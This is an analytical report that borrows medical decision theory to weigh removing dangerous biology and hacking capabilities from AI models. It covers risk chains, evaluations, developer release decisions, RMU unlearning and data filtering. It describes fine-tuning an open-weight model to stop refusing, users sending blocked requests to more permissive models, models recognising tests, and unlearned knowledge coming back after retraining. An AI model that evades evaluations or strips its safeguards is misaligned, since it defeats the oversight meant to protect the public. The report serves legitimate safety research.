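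| Change in life expectancy at age 30 | Minus 4 days | Plus 2.9 to 5.3 years | Plus 0.3 to 1.7 years |

The first sign of trouble for a BRCA carrier is usually the cancer itself, so responding later prevents less of the harm than it does with gallstones. How much less depends on the organ. UCLA Anderson Review's *BRCA Mutation* explains that screening catches most breast cancers early but is unlikely to find ovarian cancer until it is advanced and often terminal. But ovarian cancer is less common than breast cancer and mostly appears after age 55, which helps explain why Schrag and colleagues found a smaller gain from removing the ovaries than from removing the breasts.

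Kurian, Sigal and Plevritis (2010), in *Survival Analysis of Cancer Risk Reduction Strategies for BRCA1/2 Mutation Carriers*, simulated how better screening affects the choice to have preventive surgery. Without any intervention, 53% of BRCA1 carriers would survive to age 70. Removing both the breasts and the ovaries at 40 would raise this by 24 percentage points. For women who had their ovaries removed, replacing mastectomy with yearly mammograms and MRI scans would reduce that gain by only 2 to 3 points. The case for removing a healthy organ weakens as the later response improves, even if the disease remains as common.

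Kurian and colleagues also found that removing the ovaries at 40 was the best single operation for BRCA1 carriers, whereas Schrag and colleagues had found a larger gain from mastectomy. Removing the ovaries also lowers the risk of breast cancer, by about 60% according to INFORMS. The two studies may disagree partly because they made different assumptions about this reduction.

### Choosing the best age

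Schrag and colleagues found that a 30-year-old could delay removal of her ovaries by ten years with little loss of life expectancy. A woman who wants children would have good reason to wait. An analysis that counts only survival cannot determine how long she should wait, because it leaves out fertility and the other things she would lose. UCLA Anderson Review notes that every carrier would have both operations at 18 if reducing cancer risk were the only goal.

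Nohdurft and colleagues therefore looked for the ages that maximise quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health counts as less. They used a Markov decision process, a way of finding the best sequence of decisions when chance affects what happens after each one. It works as follows:

1. List the states a woman can be in. A state records her age, any cancer she has had and which operations she has already undergone. The full model covers more than four million states.
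2. List her choices in each state, such as waiting, having one operation or having both.
3. Estimate the probability of moving from each state to every other state under each choice. These probabilities depend only on her present state, which is the "Markov" assumption. Abdollahian and Das (2015) built a similar model in which women move between states once a year from age 30 to 65.
4. Give each period a value in QALYs, which is lower if she is ill or living with the effects of surgery.
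5. Work out the best choice in each state.

The last step is easiest to do backwards. At the final age there are no more decisions, so the value of each state is simply what remains of the woman's life. One period earlier, the value *V* of being in state *s* is

*V*(*s*) = the largest, over all choices *a*, of *q*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

Here *q* is the number of QALYs she gets in this period, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, and the sum covers all the states she could move to. Repeating the calculation for each earlier period gives the best choice at every age. Nohdurft and colleagues used a linear program to solve for all the values at once. In its usual form, such a program finds the smallest values for which *V*(*s*) is at least as large as the right-hand side for every available choice.

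Researchers found that for BRCA1 carriers, mastectomy is best between ages 30 and 60, and ovary removal after 40. For BRCA2 carriers, whose risks are lower, the best ages are 40 to 46 for mastectomy and after 49 for ovary removal. The researchers assumed that losing the ovaries lowers quality of life until about age 50, when menopause would have come anyway, which probably explains why BRCA2 carriers do best to wait until almost that age. The six-year window for mastectomy in BRCA2 carriers suggests that its benefits and harms nearly balance, so a BRCA2 carrier who minds the operation slightly more than average might do better never to have it.

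Nohdurft and colleagues also proved that, for a carrier who has had one of the operations, there is an age after which having the other operation always maximises her QALYs.

### The yearly-hazard rule

Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard, meaning the chance that the harm happens in year *t* if it hasn't happened already. Let *A* be the avoidable loss, *e*[(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*], which is what removal saves on average if the harm was coming. Let *v* be the value of one year's use of the function that removal destroys. Waiting another year preserves *v* but has an expected cost of *h*(*t*)*A*, so removal becomes the better choice once

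*h*(*t*) × *A* > *v*

To check this, suppose the function would otherwise last *N* years and someone removes it at time *T*. If the hazard is small, the total expected loss is approximately

*A* × (the sum of *h*(*t*) from 0 to *T*) + *v* × (*N* − *T*)

Moving *T* later by one year changes this total by *h*(*T*)*A* − *v*. If the hazard is rising, the change is negative at first and positive later, and the total is lowest where the change crosses zero.

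In an invented example, the avoidable loss is 10 QALYs and the function is worth 0.05 QALYs a year, so the person should have the surgery when the hazard reaches 0.5% a year. If the hazard is 0.1% at age 30 and rises by 0.04 percentage points a year, it reaches 0.5% at 40. Waiting from 30 to 40 preserves 0.5 QALYs of function, with an expected loss of 0.3 QALYs. Waiting another ten years would preserve another 0.5 QALYs but lose an expected 0.7.

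If the hazard is falling, the person should have the surgery at the start or not at all. The worst time to act is when *h*(*t*)*A* equals *v*, because they have already lived through the dangerous years and would give up the function just as it became safe enough to keep.

Surgery also carries one-off risks, such as dying during the operation. It is worthwhile only if the yearly benefits over the rest of the patient's life together outweigh these risks. The total benefit shrinks as the patient ages, which is one reason the best period for surgery can have an end as well as a start. UCLA Anderson Review reports that mastectomy adds no QALYs for BRCA1 carriers after 60, partly because complications become more likely.

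### What happened in randomised trials

The results of these analyses depend on assumptions about surgery and waiting. Randomised trials can test those assumptions directly, and researchers have run such trials for two conditions in which doctors try to prevent a stroke.

A brain arteriovenous malformation is a tangle of abnormal blood vessels that can bleed. Before it does, doctors can try to eliminate it with surgery, focused radiation, or by blocking the vessels from inside (embolisation). *Medical management with interventional therapy versus medical management alone* (Mohr, Overbey and colleagues, 2020) reports the final results of ARUBA, a trial of these treatments in people whose malformations had never bled. Researchers at 39 centres randomly assigned 116 patients to treatment and 110 to medical management alone (drugs for symptoms as needed). They stopped enrolment in 2013 because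 the treated group was doing much worse.

After an average of 50 months, 41 of the 116 patients assigned to treatment had had a stroke or died (12.3 per 100 patient-years), compared with 15 of the other 110 (3.4 per 100 patient-years). The planners had assumed that 22% of the treatment group would have a stroke or die within five years, but 35% did in just over four. Among patients who had a stroke or died after treatment began, the median time since their latest procedure was one day. Treatment was also often incomplete. Scans confirmed that the malformation was gone in only 47 of the 106 patients who received treatment.

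One objection is that few patients had surgery, the most reliable way to eliminate a malformation. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons points out that when the trial stopped, 30 patients in the treatment group had received only embolisation, 31 only radiation and 20 no treatment. Surgery eliminated the malformation in 21 of the 22 patients who were operated on, but 9 of the 22 had a stroke or died.

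A better objection is that four years of follow-up is too short. By then, the share of patients who had had a stroke or died was about 22 percentage points higher in the treatment group. Even if treatment eliminated all later risk, and the other patients continued to have strokes or die at 3.4 per 100 a year, it would take more than six years for the two shares to become equal. At the bleeding rate of 1.3% a year that Mohr and colleagues cite from a larger group of patients, it would take about seventeen. A young patient may live far longer than that, so ARUBA does not show which policy is better over a lifetime. Another randomised trial, the *Treatment of Brain AVMs (TOBAS) Study*, began in 2014 and should finish in 2036.

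The alternative to surgery can improve over time, as it has for people with narrowed carotid arteries, which carry blood through the neck to the brain. In two older trials summarised by NEJM Clinician, surgery to clear the artery (endarterectomy) lowered the five-year risk of stroke in people without recent symptoms from 11% to 5% in one trial and from 11.8% to 6.4% in the other. Drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol have since become much better.

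*Medical Management and Revascularization for Asymptomatic Carotid Stenosis* (Brott, Howard and Meschia, 2025) reports two trials, together known as CREST-2. All 2,485 patients had a carotid artery narrowed by at least 70% and received intensive drug treatment and health coaching. About half also had a procedure, either endarterectomy or a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open), depending on the trial.

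| | Drugs alone | Drugs and stent | Drugs alone | Drugs and endarterectomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or death in the first 44 days | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Later strokes on the same side, per year | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Total over four years | 6.0% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

Stenting caused early harm, but it then prevented 1.3 strokes per 100 patients a year, which offset the harm in about a year. Endarterectomy's benefit was 1.6 percentage points over four years, small enough that it could have been due to chance. The older trials had found a benefit of five to six points over five years. Better drugs probably explain much of the decline, because surgeons had not become worse: the early risk was no higher than the 3.1% in one of the older trials. The comparison is rough because the trials enrolled different patients and counted strokes differently.

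Patients in the drugs-only groups could still have a procedure later, and 17% to 18% did, often because they developed symptoms or the artery narrowed further. The trials therefore compared acting now with keeping the option to act later. *CREST-2 Boosts Modern Medical Therapy* concludes that drugs should be the default and that doctors should reserve procedures for carefully selected patients. That seems a little too negative about stenting, which halved the four-year risk, but Brott and colleagues calculate that different outcomes for three or four patients could have made this result statistically insignificant. They also warn that drugs improved during the trials, which could cancel the remaining benefit. If better drugs halved the yearly risk and stenting still prevented the same share of strokes, stenting would take two years instead of one to make up for its early harm.

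### What carries over to AI models

In CREST-2, everyone received the best available alternative, and the researchers measured what the procedure added. Developers need the same comparison for capability removal. A developer that compares a filtered model with an unprotected one will overstate the benefit of filtering, because the realistic alternative is a model with refusals, screening and restricted access. These safeguards may improve from one model to the next, so a good reason to filter this year's model may not apply to its successor.

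ARUBA is a reason to measure the collateral loss instead of assuming it. A developer could do this by randomly assigning willing researchers to a model with or without the capability and comparing their work. Nobody can run a similar trial to see how many epidemics removal prevents, so estimates of the avoided harm will have to come from calculations like those of Ransohoff and colleagues, who could count how often colic came before a complication. The data for AI are much weaker, because there seems to be no comparable record of how often serious misuse follows an attempt that the developer could have detected.

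Averages are also less reassuring for a single AI model. If a health service follows the best policy for thousands of gallstone patients, a few deaths will not change the overall result much, because one patient's complication doesn't make another's more likely. But a single epidemic caused with a model's help could harm millions of people at once, and no later successes would make up for it.

The yearly-hazard rule applies to AI models, with some changes. A surgeon can operate in any year, but a developer can filter pretraining data only when it trains a new model. If training a replacement takes a year and the hazard is rising, the developer has to start before the hazard reaches the limit. Before an open-weight release, the developer must weigh the capability's total hazard against its total value over all the years people will use the copies.

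The hazard from a model may also fall over time, unlike a carrier's risk of ovarian cancer in her thirties and forties. A model that finds software flaws may be most dangerous in its first months, before defenders have used similar tools to fix the flaws. Removing a capability also achieves less once other models offer it. If the hazard is falling, a surgeon would operate at the start or never. A developer that hosts a model with a removable module can do better by leaving the module out at release and restoring it when the yearly hazard times the avoidable loss drops below the yearly value of the capability.

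## Estimating the probability and size of the harm

Researchers estimate a BRCA carrier's risk of cancer by following many carriers for years and counting how many develop it. The resulting estimate, a 45% to 65% lifetime risk, is imprecise but narrow enough to act on. Nobody has comparable records of epidemics caused with a model's help, so a developer has to calculate *p* from several smaller estimates, each uncertain.

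### A chain of four links

For a model to cause serious harm, it must have the dangerous capability, someone must try to use it for harm, its help must give a real chance of success to an attempt that would otherwise fail, and the attempt must succeed. The probability of harm, *p*, is roughly the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold.

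The numbers here are invented. They describe one model over two years in service, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model has the capability | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected number of serious attempts | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of attempts in which the model makes the difference | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance that such an attempt succeeds | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

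The middle values give a *p* of 0.09%. The low values give 0.0004% and the high values 20%, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The high values are 1.5, 10, 3 and 5 times the middle ones. The logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of these factors' squared logarithms, which makes the combined factor about 21. Dividing and multiplying 0.09% by 21 gives a 90% range for *p* of 0.004% to 1.9%, a 440-fold spread.

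A range this wide can still be enough to make a decision. In the earlier worked example, the threshold for removing a capability from a hosted model was 5.7%, which is above the whole range, so the developer should wait. The threshold for durable removal before an open-weight release was 0.63%, which is within the range, so the range alone isn't enough to make that decision.

In that second case, the developer needs a single number, which should be the average over all the possibilities rather than the middle guess. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 0.5%, more than five times the middle guess, because the high possibilities raise it far more than the low ones reduce it. This is only just below the threshold, so the decision is close, but a developer that multiplied its middle guesses would think it was easy.

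More than half of the uncertainty comes from the number of attempts, which developers know little about. They mostly test for the capability. Finding it raises the middle estimate only from 0.09% to 0.15% and leaves the range about as wide. Testing is most valuable when it can convincingly show that the capability is absent, because *p* then falls to nearly zero.

### An estimate for lone attackers

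*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through a chain of this kind for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It combines historical cases, expert interviews and a forecasting survey to estimate how many people have the skills, how many could get past operational obstacles such as the police, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

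Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack without help from AI, and that the chance of an epidemic caused by one is 0.15% a year. He then supposes that AI systems enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help with planning. Under these assumptions, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to 1.05%. The chance rises less than the number of people because he considers most of the newly capable people less likely to attack than biologists with doctorates.

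Only the increase, about 0.9 percentage points, belongs in *p*, because removing a capability from AI models cannot prevent attacks that would happen anyway.

The 1.05% estimate has a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the work, and their own estimates ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%, with a median of 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they had read the analysis and had mostly the same evidence.

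The size of the harm is uncertain too. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, but considers anything from 100,000 to 10 million plausible. He estimates that AI would raise expected annual deaths from 2,000 to 14,000, and values the increase at roughly $100 billion. If removing the capability from every model eliminated 80% of that added risk, it would be worthwhile as long as the collateral loss was below $80 billion a year. But the range for expected deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or $10 billion to $2.5 trillion at the same value per death.

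A single developer should use a much smaller figure, since it controls only some of the models. The estimate also assumes that nobody adds further safeguards.

### How much models help novices

Researchers can test the third link most directly, by giving some people a model and others only the internet. They call the difference in the two groups' performance uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of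 the 76 without.

These counts give a rough 95% interval of −10 to +7 percentage points for the models' effect. The ten-point increase in Righetti's scenario is outside this interval, although his scenario concerns graduates and most participants were undergraduates. The models may still have helped, since people who had them got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

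Models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold.

Hands-on skill seems to have still been a barrier in mid-2025, but there are two reasons to doubt that it will remain one. First, models often gave participants in the laboratory trial wrong sequences and reagents, and newer models may make fewer such errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a later analysis which argues that the trial understates the risk and that people exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill. Second, machines can do some of the handwork. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI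 agents, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

The probability of harm also does not rise in direct proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This makes sense if much of the existing risk comes from laboratory accidents and skilled people, since novice uplift affects neither.

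### Evaluations as diagnostic tests

Trials with people are slow, so developers mostly rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, in which they give a model tasks related to the harm and score its answers. Like a diagnostic test, an evaluation has a sensitivity, *Se*, which is the chance of a positive result if the model is dangerous, and a specificity, *Sp*, which is the chance of a negative result if it is not.

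The probability and size of the harm can both be low, and evaluations can understate or overstate them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation can miss a capability. When Hong and colleagues ran their trial, leading models already outscored experts on biology questions, yet novices who used them were no more likely to finish the core laboratory tasks than novices who did not. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will help people in the laboratory.

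*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* gives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease, and a test is worth running only between them. Below the testing threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

The thresholds follow from comparing three policies. Let *c* be the probability that the model has the capability, *T* the cost of the test, and *B* and *H* the net benefit and net harm of removal. Leaving the capability in without a test counts as zero. Then:

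- Removing without a test gains *cB* − (1 − *c*)*H*.
- Testing, and removing only after a positive result, gains *c* × *Se* × *B* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *Sp*)*H* − *T*.

Testing is better than doing nothing when the second quantity is above zero, and better than removing straight away when it is larger than the first. Solving for *c* gives

testing threshold = [(1 − *Sp*)*H* + *T*] / [(1 − *Sp*)*H* + *Se* × *B*]

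test-treatment threshold = [*Sp* × *H* − *T*] / [*Sp* × *H* + (1 − *Se*)*B*]

In the earlier open-weight example, the harm has size 1,000, removal eliminates 80% of the risk and the collateral loss is 5. If a model with the capability has a 2.5% chance of leading to the harm, removal reduces the expected harm by 20 with a collateral loss of 5, so *B* is 15. If the model lacks the capability, removal causes only the collateral loss, so *H* is 5. Without a test, the developer should remove the capability if *c* is above 5/20, or 25%.

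If a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and running it causes a loss of 0.5, the testing threshold is 1.5/14.5, or about 10%, and the test-treatment threshold is 3.5/5.5, or about 64%. A developer who thinks the model has a 40% chance of having the capability should run the test and follow the result.

A developer who starts at 80% should not bother. A positive result would only confirm the decision to remove. After a negative result, the probability would be

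(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 33%

This is still above 25%, so the developer would remove the capability anyway. Even a free test would be pointless unless the developer had another use for the result.

A fallible test provides less reassurance when the stakes are higher. If the harm were ten times as large, the test-treatment threshold would fall from 64% to 15%, and a developer with a starting estimate of 40% should remove the capability without testing. Lower sensitivity has a similar effect. With the original stakes, reducing the test's sensitivity from 90% to 60% would narrow the range of starting estimates for which the test is worth running from 10%–64% to 15%–35%.

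Developers can fully evaluate a model only after training it. If they find a dangerous capability then, it is too late to filter the model's pretraining data, but they can still delete a removable module.

### What developers have decided

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, before it knew whether the model needed them. Its policy requires such safeguards unless the company has shown that a model is far enough below a set level of capability. Anthropic said Opus 4 had done so much better than its predecessor on key evaluations that the company "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. It was worried that the model could help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that a controlled trial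 measured an uplift of 2.53-fold for Opus 4, against 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

The new safeguards were classifiers that block a narrow class of answers about weapons, plus tighter security against theft of the weights. Anthropic expected the classifiers to increase computing only moderately, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. *H* was therefore small and *B* was large, so it was sensible to act on an inconclusive test. The same evidence would be a weaker argument for removing the knowledge itself, because removal harms legitimate users more and is harder to reverse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of inconclusive tests.

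OpenAI faced a harder choice with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, because it could not add safeguards later. Before the release, the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

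To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of ability. Then they used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as good as possible at biology with a web browser and, separately, at breaking into computer systems.

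The biology version of gpt-oss still scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every internal test, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High. The hacking version solved some self-contained hacking puzzles but scored below o3 on them. In harder tests that simulated whole computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the original gpt-oss's level.

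Fine-tuning the model before testing it makes the test more sensitive, because a refusal or a lack of practice can no longer hide a capability. The test was still not perfectly sensitive, because the training data were fairly small. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

By 2026, ruling out danger from the strongest models had become harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that evaluations clearly showed the company's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that the company can no longer give that assurance for current models. Claude Fable 5 therefore restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions, which affects many more legitimate researchers than the narrow filters on Opus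 4.

Open-weight developers have relied more on comparison with other models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the company's first open-weight model as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means Beam does not materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open models. The company describes pretraining filters that mainly covered duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and it plans to filter for individual harms in future.

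Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious position in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote together. They argue that open-weight models need more conservative triggers before release because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The threshold formula implies the same when *r* is low.

### If the same help is available elsewhere

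OpenAI's second question and Reflection AI's rating both depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If an attacker can get the same help from another model or from the internet, removing the capability from one model achieves little, which lowers *e* in the formula. If 90% of would-be attackers would find equally good help elsewhere, *e* in the open-weight example falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and the threshold rises from 0.63% to 6.3%.

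The argument is sound for a single decision and strongest for information that anyone can find online. But every developer can use it to justify leaving the capability in. If five open models offer the same help, each developer can correctly say that removing the capability from one model would change almost nothing. Removing it from all five might eliminate most of the risk, but that would require an agreement or a regulation that covers all the developers.

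Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without any single release making a clear difference. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. If each new model helps novices 5% more than the best one before it, no single release looks important, but after 20 releases models help them 2.65 times as much. Under Reflection AI's definition, the twentieth model could still be rated Limited.

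When safeguards block a request, the substitutes are not always as good. In two of the cases that Anthropic describes, researchers used other models for requests that its classifiers had blocked or would have blocked. One platform, which served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, automatically switched to a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. In the other case, a bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have provided mostly clerical help. The first case supports the marginal-risk argument. In the second, the safeguards did not stop the work, but they reduced the help the researcher received.

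### Misuse so far

AI is misused for computer crime often enough that cases can be counted. Anthropic reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted operations by suspected state groups, criminals and activists. One suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The probability of this kind of harm is close to 1. It is uncertain how much of the damage the attackers could have done without a model, or with a different one.

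The evidence on biology is much thinner. Anthropic describes five cases, none of which involved an attack. Working scientists, some with links to military or state programmes, used Claude for research on chikungunya virus, bird flu, relatives of smallpox, venoms and toxins. They or their suppliers hid where they were, and some hid what they were working on. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm or read the cases as a sign of imminent attacks. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

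These cases are better evidence about skilled researchers in institutions than about the lone attackers in Righetti's estimate. They show that such researchers want access to leading models and will work around restrictions to get it, but they don't show how many people want to start an epidemic. They also include only cases that a developer detected on its own servers and chose to publish, so they are neither a complete count nor a typical sample.

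The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an attack as yet to happen. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is *e*^(−*λn*), where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one a year. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

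Developers could learn more from failed attempts, which are presumably much more frequent. If they published how many accounts they ban each year for apparent attempts to make weapons of mass destruction, forecasters would have some evidence on the number of attempts, the most uncertain step in the hypothetical chain above. The count would leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

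## How much removal achieves and how long it lasts

The share of the risk that removal eliminates, *e*, depends on how far a model's ability in the removed subject falls and on durability, or how hard it is to bring the ability back. For example, unlearning often lowers test scores more than filtering does, but the scores recover sooner.

### Measuring what a model knows

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which researchers still use to measure dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the public ones cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge. Experts also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. One model scored about the same on these as on the public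 biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in.

Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If removal lowers a model's score from *a* to *b*, the share of measured knowledge it eliminates is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* − 25)

Li and colleagues consider a low score fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts it knows into a working sequence of steps.

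### Unlearning with RMU

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU spoils these numbers when the text is about the target subject:

1. Collect a "forget" set of texts on the target subject and a "retain" set of ordinary text.
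2. Pick one layer and draw a random direction **u**, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Fine-tune the model so that its activations on the forget texts move towards a large multiple of **u**.
4. At the same time, penalise any change in its activations on the retain texts.

If *M* stands for the activations of the model during fine-tuning and *M*₀ for those of the original, RMU minimises

average of ‖*M*(forget text) − *c***u**‖² + *α* × average of ‖*M*(retain text) − *M*₀(retain text)‖²

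Here *c* sets the size of the noise and *α* sets how strongly the method protects other subjects. When the text is about the target subject, the later layers receive nearly the same oversized noise whatever the text says, so they get little information about its content.

On the benchmark's biology questions, RMU cut the score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion weights, from 75.3% to 30.7%, removing 89% of its margin above guessing. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, but RMU did much more damage to a smaller model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two dangerous questions. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

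Despite these results, Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They also left fine-tuning attacks out of their threat model, reasoning that a developer who hosts a model can apply unlearning last, just before serving it. That reasoning does not apply to open-weight models.

### A test for hidden knowledge

If an unlearned model answers correctly after some fine-tuning, it may have had the knowledge all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to separate these two explanations:

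1. Choose facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The retraining data contains no information about the last fifth of the questions, so if the model now answers them correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights. If it does no better than chance, they were probably gone.

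Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the answer been the other year. In the language of information theory, the unlearned weights *U*(*θ*) and the answer *Y* have zero mutual information:

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

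Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy on the last fifth back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery because guessing also earns points. If the original scored 60%, the unlearned model would score about 53%, which is 80% of the original's score above guessing. Most of the knowledge came back even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that it ruined the model's performance on other subjects.

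They found one exception, when they fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them. In that case, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so these methods had removed nearly everything. Studies that insert made-up facts by fine-tuning and then unlearn them may therefore overestimate how well unlearning works.

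The test can prove that knowledge is present but not that it is absent, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and uncovering some facts might then not uncover the rest. The test also works only for separate facts. A skill such as programming does not divide into independent parts, so nobody can retrain a model on some parts and test it on the others.

### Why unlearning hides and filtering prevents

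Pretraining spreads knowledge of a subject through many of a model's layers. The unlearning method RMU requires only that activations at one layer turn into noise, which a small change to three layers can achieve. Its objective does not reward erasing the facts stored elsewhere, so another small change can undo the effect and make those facts usable again.

*Position* (2026), a paper on misuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that testing a model's outputs cannot by itself show whether unlearning has removed the influence of a training text. The model may keep what the paper calls a derived capability, such as a way of reasoning that it learned from the text and applies to other problems.

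Filtering training data acts before a model learns the dangerous knowledge, so there is no hidden knowledge to uncover later. But some relevant text always gets through, so the effect of filtering depends mostly on how developers decide what to leave out.

### Filtering documents

The simplest approach is to accept or reject whole documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic tried this for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned a small language model to score each document for harmfulness and discarded those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

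Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the score fell from 8.7 points above guessing to 5.8. The figure is imprecise because the unfiltered model knew little. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and if that is one standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%.

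The study also shows that a filter is hard to judge without training a model on its output. A large model following written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check the small model's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

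O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, did test this, on models with 6.9 billion weights that they trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter had two stages:

1. A keyword list, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers, flagged any document with at least two listed terms. About 91% of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and rejected those that were really about dangerous biology. A public health notice that mentioned pathogens could stay.

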